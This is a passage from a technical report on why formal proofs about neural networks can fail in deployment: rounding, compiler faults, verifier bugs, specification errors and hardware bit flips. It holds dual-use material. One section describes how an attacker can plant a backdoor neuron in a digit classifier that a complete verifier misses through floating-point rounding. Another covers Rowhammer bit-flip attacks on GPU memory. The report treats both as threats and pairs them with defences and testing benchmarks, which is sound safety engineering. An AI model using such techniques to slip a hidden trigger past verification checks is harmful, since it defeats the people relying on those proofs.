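Another remedy is to change the deployed network so that a verifier can analyse it exactly. In *fixed-point* arithmetic, every number is a whole-number multiple of one step size. With steps of 1/64, the computer stores a gap of 20 m as 1,280. It calculates h1 as 2,560 − 1,280 = 1,280, multiplies by −6 to get −7,680, and divides by 64 to get −120, which stands for −1.875.

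Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits in memory, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. Rounding happens only at known points, such as the division by 64. The set r(x) therefore contains a single output, which every correct implementation produces. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising way to achieve practical soundness.

Giacobbe and colleagues built a verifier for quantized networks that reproduces the calculation bit for bit, so rounding cannot cause a false proof. But it is slow. The median time per picture was 18 minutes with 6 bits and almost nine hours with 10 bits. On a larger network of 2,238 neurons, it proved 99% of the pictures robust at 6 bits and ran out of time on all of them at 7 bits or more. These figures date from 2019, so newer tools may well be faster.

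Using fewer bits makes verification faster, but a network may need more bits to be robust than to be accurate. In this study, the network reached 90% accuracy with 7 bits but needed 9 bits before 90% of the pictures were robust.

Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get much of the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If all inputs and weights are multiples of fixed steps, the exact result of a layer's sums is also a multiple of a known step. If the accumulated rounding error is less than half that step, rounding the result to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. The steps must be coarse enough for this to work, and few researchers had studied how to train robust networks under that restriction.

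### Verifying the program itself

When engineers must keep floating point, they can try to verify the actual program. Software verifiers follow the exact rules of the processor's arithmetic, so their proofs don't depend on a margin. Manino and colleagues tested how well this works using NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification tasks that they released in October 2025. Each task consists of a C program and a property to check, and the team established the correct verdicts in advance as far as possible.

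One task concerns SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

softsign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

SoftSign never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit arithmetic. Its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.9374999 at about 15.0000029. Adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart. The denominator is therefore rounded up while the numerator is not rounded, which lowers the quotient. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would correctly prove that the function never decreases, but the proof would not hold for the 32-bit program.

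The tasks range from single functions like this to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues ran eight well-established software verifiers on all of them, with 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the verifiers returned the correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%. On the rest, they ran out of time or memory, or stopped without a verdict.

So more than one in five of the definite verdicts was wrong. Most of these were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, classified ten unsafe programs as safe. CBMC had the most correct verdicts, with 371 right and 121 wrong. ESBMC had 162 right and none wrong. The paper's authors all help to develop ESBMC, though they used the published version unchanged.

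The average success rate fell quickly with network size, from 42% on single layers to 3% on a group of small control networks from the verification competition. No tool solved anything on three networks that estimate probabilities. These competition networks have at most a few hundred neurons, far fewer than verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can handle.

Another difficulty is that C programs call a library for functions such as exponentials, and different libraries may round the results differently. The team supplied the source code of two such libraries so the verifiers could analyse it with the rest of the program. CBMC and another tool, Pinaka, then made far fewer mistakes, but results improved little overall.

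The tools have improved, though not steadily, since an earlier version of the benchmark exposed their mistakes. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 tasks correctly but got ten wrong, while its 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114.

For now, this remedy suits small networks on simple chips, where the code fixes the order of addition. A proof about a C program doesn't cover the same network on a graphics processor that adds in another order. The remedy is probably the best choice for a controller as small as the braking network if fixed point isn't an option. A larger network needs either a generous margin or a coarse enough fixed-point version.

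### When the compiler is wrong

Even a proof about source code assumes that the compiler correctly translates the code into instructions for the processor. In 2025, a compiler fault affected one of Anthropic's Claude language models. Anthropic described the fault in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September as it closed the incident report *Model output quality* (2025).

Users had complained for weeks about poor answers. InfoQ (2025) summarises the three overlapping causes:

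- An error in routing sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted the output of several models.
- A bug in XLA, the compiler for those chips, affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The compiler bug affected an operation called approximate top-k. A language model scores each *token*, a word or piece of a word that could come next, and a top-k operation picks the k tokens with the highest scores. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens, which exposed the bug. In the terms of the first section, this change elsewhere in the program activated a dormant fault.

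If someone had proved a property of Haiku 3.5's learned function, the proof would have remained true during those two weeks, because the weights were correct and the fault was in the machine instructions. A correct proof about the source code would not have revealed the fault either. Only a check of the compiled program, or a compiler that has been proved correct, would cover the step from source code to machine instructions.

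Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints hard to interpret. The wrong server setting was the easiest to recognise because it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The company reversed the change that caused this, then added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test can catch the same symptom again, but it would miss a compiler fault that replaces one plausible English word with another.

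## Errors in the verifier itself

Verifiers are programs too, and even one whose method is sound on paper can contain bugs, just as compilers can.

In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of problems on small vision transformers to the annual verification competition. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, and the verifier Marabou returned "proved" for every one. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Many of the properties may well be true even though Marabou had not proved them.

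### Why a false "proved" is hard to notice

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "proved" verdict comes with no such input, so researchers mostly compare verifiers with each other. If one returns "proved" and another finds a genuine counterexample, the first is wrong. On the hardest problems, however, the other verifiers often run out of time, and a verifier that wrongly returns "proved" because of a bug then looks better than its competitors. The designers of the transformer problems had also removed most of those with easily found counterexamples, so a program that always printed "proved" would have scored very well.

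A counterexample can be hard to find even in a tiny network. Suppose someone adds three neurons to the braking network that weaken the braking by up to 3 m/s², but only at gaps between 12.344 and 12.346 m. At 12.345 m the output is now about −0.53 instead of −3.53, which violates "a ≤ −2 whenever the gap is at most 20 m". The property fails over only about one millimetre of the range, so a gap picked at random has roughly one chance in 20,000 of revealing the violation. Most programs that search for counterexamples follow the slope of the output, here towards weaker braking. Unless their steps are tiny, they skip over the altered gaps and end up at 20 m, where the output is exactly −2 and the property holds.

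Whoever added the spike knows that the property is false, though, and can use the network to test verifiers, because any verifier that returns "proved" has a bug.

### Training networks with hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea with 26 small networks. Some are fully connected, some are convolutional and two are vision transformers. Most use ReLU, but four use tanh or sigmoid, which are smooth S-shaped activation functions.

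The data are random numbers with random labels, since the networks are only used to test verifiers. Each network comes with 20 test inputs, and the property to prove is robustness within a radius of 0.2 or 0.5 around each one. For ten of the inputs, the team picked a random point near the edge of the ball around the input and trained the network to give the wrong label there. The other ten have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

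The loss is the sum of two parts that work against each other:

- One part raises the wrong label's score at the planted point until it leads by 0.01, and then stops. A bigger lead would make the counterexample easier to find.
- The other part is adversarial training. A program repeatedly searches each ball for inputs with the wrong label, and training corrects the network at those inputs.

Correcting the newest inputs tended to undo earlier corrections, so the team kept training on inputs from the last 300 rounds. In a separate test on four settings, no counterexamples stayed hidden when training used only the newest inputs. Without the limit of 0.01, at most 1.2 out of ten stayed hidden on average.

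Finally, the team attacked the trained networks with much stronger searches, including one with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each. The searches did not find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. The team measured how far the planted counterexamples were from an input with the correct label in two networks, and the average distance was less than 0.001.

### Which verifiers returned false proofs

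The team tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds per property. Five of the 26 networks produced false proofs:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs by α,β-CROWN | By NeuralSAT | By Marabou (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, radius 0.5 | 9 | 6 or 9 | 3 or 9 | 0 |
| Convolutional with tanh | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
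| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Where the table gives two numbers, the result depended on whether the verifier split the inputs or the neurons' cases. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no false proofs, but neither can analyse the transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because of the same bug. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute limits on a network's values. An average pooling layer moves a window across a picture and replaces the numbers in each window with their average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so that windows never overlap. The test networks broke this assumption, and the library computed wrong limits without reporting an error.

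A simplified example shows how this can produce a false proof. Take three pixels x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and a window two pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time. The averages are (x1 + x2)/2 and (x2 + x3)/2. If the next layer adds them, the sum can reach 2, because x2 counts in both. A program that counted x2 only once would compute an upper limit of 1.5 and wrongly conclude that the sum never exceeds 1.6.

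The library's developers used the team's test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how the verifier interacts with part of the commercial solver Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

Running a second verifier may not catch an error if both verifiers share the code that causes it. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could agree on a false proof because both relied on the same faulty code, yet most people would take their agreement as confirmation because the two tools come from different research groups.

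A verifier that passes this benchmark can still have serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the convolutional networks. In one experiment, the damaged verifiers discarded a random share of their subproblems at each step without checking them, and the benchmark caught this only when the share reached at least 38%. In the other, the verifiers shrank the ranges they computed, and the benchmark caught this only when the reduction was at least 26%. A verifier could therefore skip a third of its subproblems and still pass on these networks, although the team presents the results as evidence that the benchmark works. One likely reason is that the networks are hard to verify, and a verifier that runs out of time can't return a false proof.

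### A backdoor that a complete verifier missed

Those bugs were accidental, but *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that an attacker can design a network to exploit a verifier's weaknesses. Its main target was MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Jia and Rinard also attacked. MIPVerify turns the network and the property into constraints and passes them to a separate solver, which uses floating-point arithmetic.

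The team added a backdoor to a classifier of handwritten digits. One of its neurons computes

ReLU(10¹⁷·s − 10¹⁷ + 1)

where s is 1 if the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, and normally 0 if it is black. With a bright pixel, the exact result is 1, which switches the backdoor on and shifts every label by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. The network in use adds the 1 last and also gets 1. The solver apparently adds in a different order and loses the 1 to rounding, so the backdoor never switches on in its calculation.

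Here the proof is false even for the exact function, so the error is in the verifier. In the harder networks that Szász and colleagues built, by contrast, the exact function was harmless and only the deployed network behaved incorrectly.

The top left pixel is black in every picture in the dataset, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor. But brightening that pixel slightly changes the label, so no picture is robust at the radius of 0.1 that the team used. MIPVerify should therefore have reported that 100% of the test pictures are vulnerable, but it reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network. In less thorough tests of other verifiers, Neurify wrongly returned "safe" for all 1,000 pictures, nnenum for 180 out of 980 and RefinePoly for 33 out of 980.

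A reviewer would probably notice a weight of 10¹⁷, but an attacker can get the same factor by multiplying smaller weights across many layers. With 50 layers, weights of about 2 are enough to produce the rounding error.

As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This had no measurable effect on the classifier's accuracy, but it stops the two huge numbers from cancelling. Their difference is then usually in the millions, so it doesn't matter if the solver loses the 1. About half the time the difference is negative, and the backdoor can never switch on. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the solver can detect it. In a test where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 98.3% of the pictures.

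If the random change disables the backdoor, a proof about the changed network is correct but does not apply to the original. Engineers must either deploy the changed network or repeat the test with new random changes. The defence works only against this trick, and Zombori and colleagues expect that attackers could find others.

### How the competition handles wrong verdicts

In the verification competition, the organisers usually don't know the right answers. When verifiers disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that reports a counterexample. They run the network on the counterexample, and if the output violates the property, the verifiers that returned "proved" were wrong.

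In VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, a correct verdict earns 10 points, no verdict earns nothing, and a wrong one loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a benchmark with 12 properties, the verifier CORA got 11 right and one wrong, and scored −40.

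That year the organisers ran into a new problem. Some counterexamples broke the property on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. They therefore scored the main part of the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking whether an output breaks a property. These are the wrong results, which include claims of a counterexample without a valid one to support them:

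| Verifier | Wrong, strict scoring | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

All the additional errors seem to be "proved" verdicts, because each verifier's number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as its errors rose. SobolBox's developer never claimed that its proofs were sound, so its errors are unsurprising. The other verifiers made a few dozen errors among thousands of verdicts, which is a low rate but higher than people expect of a proof.

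Under strict scoring, two tools could even earn points for contradictory answers. On a benchmark of 200 properties of image classifiers, NNV came first with 190 proofs and no penalty. But α,β-CROWN earned points for counterexamples to 29 of the same properties, so for at least 19 of them, both a proof and a counterexample counted as correct. With the tolerance, NNV had 19 wrong results overall and fell from fifth place to sixth. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

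Neither count reliably measures the number of false proofs. With the tolerance, some correct proofs may count as errors, because an output just within the limit can now count as a violation. Both counts also miss every false proof for which no verifier found a counterexample.

Benchmarks with known answers could close this gap. The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which every property is false, and SAT ReLU, which turns logic puzzles with known solutions into networks. But the organisers still relied on counterexamples from the participants, and only plan to explore using the known answers in future. A false proof on SoundnessBench was therefore penalised only if another verifier found the hidden counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had tried to make these counterexamples hard to find.

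### Proofs that a second program can check

Testing can reveal bugs in a verifier but can't show that it has none. Formally verifying the verifier is possible in principle, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible because a mature verifier is a large and complex library. A more practical remedy is for the verifier to produce a *certificate*, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this ability to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

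Suppose the verifier has to prove that the original braking network always brakes harder than 1 m/s² when the gap is at most 20 m. A counterexample would be a gap in this range with a ≥ −1. It would have to satisfy the four constraints in the first column of this table:

| Constraint | Reason | Multiplier | Constraint × multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1·h1 + 0.1·h2 ≤ 1 | a ≥ −1 in a counterexample | 1 | 0.1·h1 + 0.1·h2 ≤ 1 |
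| −h1 − d ≤ −40 | ReLU(40 − d) is never less than 40 − d | 0.1 | −0.1·h1 − 0.1·d ≤ −4 |
| −h2 ≤ 0 | a ReLU never returns a negative number | 0.1 | −0.1·h2 ≤ 0 |
| d ≤ 20 | the property covers gaps up to 20 m | 0.1 | 0.1·d ≤ 2 |

Adding up the last column makes h1, h2 and d cancel on the left, and the right side is 1 − 4 + 0 + 2 = −1. The result is

0 ≤ −1

which is impossible, so no counterexample exists. The certificate consists of the four multipliers 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The checker makes sure that none is negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality, and then does the multiplication and addition. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers, or whether it rounded or contained bugs along the way. A standard theorem, Farkas' lemma, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints like these has no solution.

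Larger networks usually need case splits. The certificate is then a tree that branches wherever the verifier split a ReLU into its two cases, and each branch ends in a list of multipliers. The checker goes through the whole tree and confirms that no case is missing. It would therefore reject a certificate from a verifier that had discarded some subproblems, like the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues damaged.

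If rounding has led the verifier to a false proof, the check fails at the end of some branch of the proof tree and the user gets a warning. Sometimes the property is still true and only the certificate is faulty. Isac and colleagues suggest passing the failed branch to a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic and inserting its proof into the tree.

### Cost and coverage of certificates

Checking a single case takes little work, but a proof can have a great many cases. Suppose a proof about an ACAS Xu network has 10,000 cases, each with 1,000 multipliers of 8 bytes. The certificate would take up 80 MB, more than a thousand times the size of the network. Researchers are still working on making proofs smaller, for example in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026).

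Making the checker more trustworthy also makes it slower. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a design that can itself be formally verified and that uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't affect the check. Users who need more speed can replace the verified data structures with ordinary ones, or accept some parts of a proof without checking them. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, this line of work has led to the first certified proof checker for neural networks, meaning one with its own proof of correctness.

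Certificates like the one above suit ReLU networks because all the constraints are linear once the verifier has chosen a case for each ReLU. Tanh and sigmoid remain curved however finely the verifier splits their input ranges, so a certificate must also prove that the straight lines used as bounds enclose the curve. Unfortunately, Marabou returned its false proofs on a tanh network and the transformers.

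Zhou and colleagues point out that the method of Isac and colleagues works with only one verifier. The range of methods is growing, though. Kaulen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by NeuralSAT's developers on generating and checking proofs, and another that combines certificates with simplified versions of the network. In the long term, the competition's organisers want to require a certificate for every "proved" verdict.

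### What still has to be trusted

Users still have to trust the checker. An expert can read all of it if it is short, and if someone has verified it with a proof tool, users can trust that tool instead.

They must also trust the translation of the network into constraints. In the example above, the checker assumes that h1 is ReLU(40 − d). If the verifier and the checker both used the same faulty code to translate an average pooling layer, the checker would accept a false proof. A checker with its own translation could catch the bug, unless its developers had made the same mistake. The lack of formal semantics in the exchange format ONNX makes this harder, although a working group has begun to develop a version for safety-related systems.

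The specification can be wrong too. Verifiers normally read it in VNN-LIB, a format in which engineers describe counterexamples to the property instead of the property itself. To prove that a picture of a 3 keeps its label, they must ask for an input where 0 *or* 1 *or* any other wrong label scores at least as high as 3. If someone writes *and* instead of *or*, the verifier searches only for inputs where all nine wrong labels score that high at once. A network that confuses 3 with 8 could then pass with a valid certificate.

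Such a mistake is easy to overlook. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. They also complained in early 2025 that the format had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning. Its developers announced the release of version 2.0 on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025. Newer languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR let engineers write a short, readable specification and generate the long file automatically, but the program that generates it must also be correct.

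## Bit flips and other hardware faults

Even if the specification, the verifier and the compiler are all correct, a proof about a car's neural network can stop applying while the car is running, because a memory fault can change a stored weight or the processor can miscalculate.

*Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a review of research on hardware faults, lists radiation, ageing and too low a supply voltage among the causes. A *transient* fault happens once, for example when a particle flips a bit in a chip that works normally afterwards. A *permanent* fault, such as a memory cell that always returns 1, remains. *Intermittent* faults come and go with temperature or load. Attackers can also cause faults with lasers or by interfering with memory, voltage or the clock signal (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*).

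A flipped weight stays wrong for every input until the program reloads the weights, whereas a flipped activation (the output of a neuron) affects only one run of the network. A defective multiplier can produce wrong results even when every stored number and instruction is right, and a flipped instruction can make the processor do something else. In all these cases the proof remains true, but it is about a function that the car no longer computes.

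### One flipped bit in the braking network

The quantized version of the braking network, this report's running example, computes a = −(6/64)·h1 − (6/64)·h2. The first −6 is stored in 8 bits as 11111010. In two's complement notation, the first bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the total is −128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 2 = −6.

If the first bit flips, the weight becomes 122. At a gap of 20 m, h1 is 20 and h2 is zero, so the output changes from −1.875 to 122 × 20/64, or about +38 m/s². No car can accelerate that hard, but this one would try. The table gives the result for each of the eight bits:

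| Value of the flipped bit | Weight becomes | Output at 20 m (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 122/64 | +38.1 |
| 64 | −70/64 | −21.9 |
| 32 | −38/64 | −11.9 |
| 16 | −22/64 | −6.9 |
| 8 | −14/64 | −4.4 |
| 4 | −2/64 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −8/64 | −2.5 |
| 1 | −5/64 | −1.6 |

Without a fault, the output always lies between −5.625 and 0. A simple range check would therefore reject the first four results but accept −0.6, which is only a third of the intended braking. The same flips in the second weight have no effect at 20 m or more, because h2 is zero there, so a test at those distances would miss them.

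### Which bits, formats and layers matter most

In floating point, flips in the exponent bits are the most dangerous. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.1 gives about 6,552 in the standard 16-bit format, and about 3.4 × 10³⁷ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a longer exponent that is common in training. Flipping the last fraction bit changes 0.1 by less than 0.001 in either format. In 8-bit two's complement, no single flip can change a weight by more than 128 steps, which is a change of 2 in the braking network. This limit helps explain why quantized networks tend to withstand bit flips better, as Zhang and colleagues note.

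In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured the effect of bit flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. They tried each flip in 50 placements, so that it hit different weights, and reported the worst result. Flips in the highest exponent bit reduced average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%. Flips in the fraction changed no classifier's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points. For one of the exponent flips, trying eight placements instead of 50 was enough to destroy almost all the accuracy.

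Training shows a similar pattern. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter language model in bfloat16 and flipped bits in the inputs to its matrix multiplications in about one in ten training steps. Only exponent bits had a measurable effect. The highest three produced NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an invalid calculation, and the next two made the model less accurate. The fault rate was higher than on real hardware, so the experiment shows which bits are sensitive but not how often training fails in practice.

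They saw no noticeable effect from flipping the sign bit, but it can still matter in a braking system. Flipping the sign of the first weight in the original braking network changes it from −0.1 to +0.1. At 20 m, the car would then accelerate at 2 m/s² instead of braking at 2 m/s². Such a change may barely reduce a large network's average accuracy, but it can still violate a property that must hold for every input.

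The evidence on layers is less consistent. In experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, most faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, had little lasting effect. Faults in the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, sometimes raised the size of the gradient (the list of proposed changes) from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that faults did persist in one part of the forward pass, the calculation of the queries and keys that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. In the backward pass, the exponents of the gradients mattered more than the location of the fault.

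Zhang and colleagues studied trained networks and found the largest share of vulnerable parameters in the early layers of ACAS Xu but in the middle layers of small digit classifiers. Engineers who want to protect only the most sensitive layers therefore have to analyse their own network.

### Memory disturbance in graphics processors

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges. Accessing one row of cells very frequently can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In 2025, Lin and colleagues demonstrated it on a graphics processor, NVIDIA's A6000. They found only eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested, and none on two other processor models.

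A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models with error correction off. On the A6000 the figure was 114,488, compared with 16 in the earlier study. If the flips were evenly spread, the highest of these rates would flip about five bits in an ACAS Xu network, which has 13,305 parameters, stored at 8 bits per parameter.

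This threat requires an attacker who can run programs on the same processor, as customers of a shared cloud service can. A car whose computer runs only the manufacturer's software is much less exposed.

Other types of memory are vulnerable too. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports tests on HBM2, the stacked memory in some server processors. Disturbed chips had roughly 1.6 to 2.4 times as many flips as chips left alone for the same time. However, the chips went one to four seconds without a refresh, which restores the charges. Memory in use is normally refreshed every few dozen milliseconds, so the result reveals a weakness in the chips but doesn't show that they lose data in ordinary use.

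### Silent data corruption in training

Hardware can also go wrong without an attacker. In *silent data corruption*, hardware returns a wrong result without any sign of an error. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied real faulty hardware instead of injecting faults. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy machine running the same training. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so any difference in results had to come from the hardware. To measure each part of the calculation's errors separately, they overwrote the faulty machine's results with the correct ones after each part.

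In this test, three of the 15 machines made no errors. On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the values from one part of the calculation were wrong. Errors came in bursts separated by long periods of correct results, which helps explain how a faulty machine can pass a short test. When the team compared whole gradients, the error was never more than 5.1% of the correct gradient's size.

Small errors can still accumulate. When the team let them accumulate, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, although the training loss stayed similar. During further training of finished models, some faulty machines caused sudden jumps in the loss, and a few of these jumps ruined the model.

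For verification, corruption during training resembles a training fault, because the verifier checks the weights after the damage has occurred. A bit flip after verification is harder to deal with, because the verifier has not checked the new weights.

### Bringing bit flips inside the proof

Engineers can include such flips in the specification:

for every x in X and every change of at most k bits, the output lies in Y

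The verifier must then prove the property for the original network and for every network that the permitted flips could produce.

In the braking example, suppose that one bit of the first output weight may flip. The property "a ≤ 0 whenever the gap is at most 20 m" is then false, because the weight could become 122/64. If special hardware protects the first bit, the other seven flips leave the weight between −70/64 and −2/64. Interval arithmetic can use this range just as it uses a range of inputs. For gaps up to 20 m, h1 is at least 20, so the first product is at most −(2/64) × 20 = −0.625. The second product is never positive, so the car brakes at 0.625 m/s² or harder at all these gaps, whichever of the seven bits flips.

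BFAVerifier, the tool that Zhang and colleagues developed, applies this idea to larger quantized networks in two stages:

1. It replaces one parameter at a time with ranges that contain every value the flips could produce, then computes limits on the network's output. Where the limits are too wide for a proof, it splits the range and tries again.
2. It passes any parameters it couldn't clear to an exact solver, which either completes the proof or finds a flip and an input that break the property.

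The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. The general problem is NP-complete, but analysing many flips together greatly reduces the computation. On digit classifiers with 8-bit weights, the first stage took about 15 hours of GPU time, while checking each altered network separately took 488 hours and cleared slightly fewer parameters.

The results for ACAS Xu are worrying. Zhang and colleagues began with 55 pairs of network and property for which they had already proved that the property holds without faults, then allowed one, two or four flips in any single parameter. Of the 165 tasks, BFAVerifier proved 14, found counterexamples for 133, and ran out of time after an hour on 18. For every property, flips in at least 98% of the parameters were harmless on average, but one vulnerable parameter is enough to make the property false.

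In one test on six small digit classifiers, a single bit flip could change the label of an unaltered picture in 69 of 120 cases. Two larger classifiers, with three and five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, did much better. BFAVerifier proved 612 of 720 tasks, found counterexamples for 20 and ran out of time on 88.

These proofs cover flips in only one stored parameter, not flipped activations or a faulty multiplier. Allowing one flip in each of two ACAS Xu parameters would give about 5.7 billion combinations, which the team leaves to future work. They justify the restriction on the grounds that attack tools typically manage only one flip. That was reasonable in early 2025, but it looks optimistic for unprotected graphics memory since the 2026 results.

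### How many neurons can fail

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, in *When Neurons Fail*, ask how many whole neurons can fail before a network becomes too inaccurate. Their simplest result concerns a network with one hidden layer and makes these assumptions:

- every hidden neuron's output lies between 0 and 1
- without faults, the network's output is always within ε′ of the correct value
- the user can accept an error of up to ε
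- a failed neuron outputs 0

If w is the size of the largest weight between the hidden layer and the output, the network tolerates any N failures as long as

N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

Each failed neuron removes at most w × 1 from the output, so N failures change it by at most N·w. The original error is at most ε′, so the total error is at most ε′ + N·w, which the condition keeps within ε.

Suppose the network is accurate to within 0.04, the user needs accuracy to within 0.1, and no output weight exceeds 0.01. The network can then lose any six neurons, since 0.06/0.01 = 6. If one weight is 0.05, the bound falls to one neuron, however small the others are. Networks therefore tolerate more failures when their computation is spread evenly over many spare neurons. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also show that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the network or the function it approximates.

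A neuron that returns wrong values can do more harm than one that returns zero. If a faulty neuron in this example could output anything from −10 to 10, it could change the result by up to 0.11, so the network couldn't tolerate even one such fault. With no limit on the faulty value, one neuron could cause an error of any size.

The bound doesn't apply directly to the original braking network, because its ReLU neurons can output more than 1, but the same reasoning does. If h1 fails, the car doesn't brake at all at 20 m. Engineers could replace h1 with ten identical neurons, each with an output weight of −0.01. For gaps up to 20 m, losing one of them would weaken the braking by at most 0.4 m/s². If a verifier had proved a ≤ −2.4 for the intact network, a ≤ −2 would still hold after any one of the ten failed.

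Two of the assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice. The error must stay within ε′ for *every* input, which a good test score can't guarantee. The model also treats neurons as separate physical parts that fail independently. In a graphics processor, the same circuits compute many neurons, so one defect can affect a large part of the network. In networks with several layers, errors can grow on the way to the output. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui extend their bound to these networks, but the extended bound depends on the weights and the number of neurons in every later layer.

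### What hardware protection leaves uncovered

Instead of tolerating faults, engineers can try to detect or correct them. The usual methods cover different faults:

| Protection | Faults it handles | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory (ECC) | Corrects one flip in a block of memory and detects two | Three or more flips in a block, wrong calculations, errors on unprotected connections |
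| Checksum of the stored weights | Most changes to the weights since the last check | Later changes, wrong activations, wrong calculations |
| Checksums in matrix multiplication | Most wrong products and sums | Activation functions, errors too small to distinguish from rounding |
| Two runs and a comparison | Faults that affect only one run | Wrong weights that both runs read, permanent faults in a shared chip |
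| Three copies and a majority vote | Any fault in one copy | Faults that two copies share, faults in the voting circuit |

ECC stores a few extra bits with each block of data. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found that ECC on the A6000 slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. These overheads are modest, but *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that graphics processors with this type of memory commonly leave ECC off by default.

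ECC would have corrected the isolated flips found in 2025. Lin and colleagues found many more flips in 2026, including 387 pairs and two triples, each within a single 16-byte block. ECC can detect a pair but not correct it, and it can miss a triple. When they attacked an A6000 with ECC on, it suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and some triple errors passed through ECC unnoticed. An uncorrectable error stops the processor until someone resets it, so a controller that depends on the processor needs a backup.

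*ScaleDisturb* (2026) reports even more flips in one place, with up to 40 in one 64-bit word of ordinary computer memory. In tests at 80 °C on modules from three manufacturers, between 26% and 55% of the words had at least three flips.

BFAVerifier's proofs add little when memory has ECC, because they mostly cover faults that ECC would correct anyway. Each proof covers flips in only one weight. A 16-byte block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, so three flips that defeat ECC will usually hit more than one. The proofs are more useful for devices without ECC.

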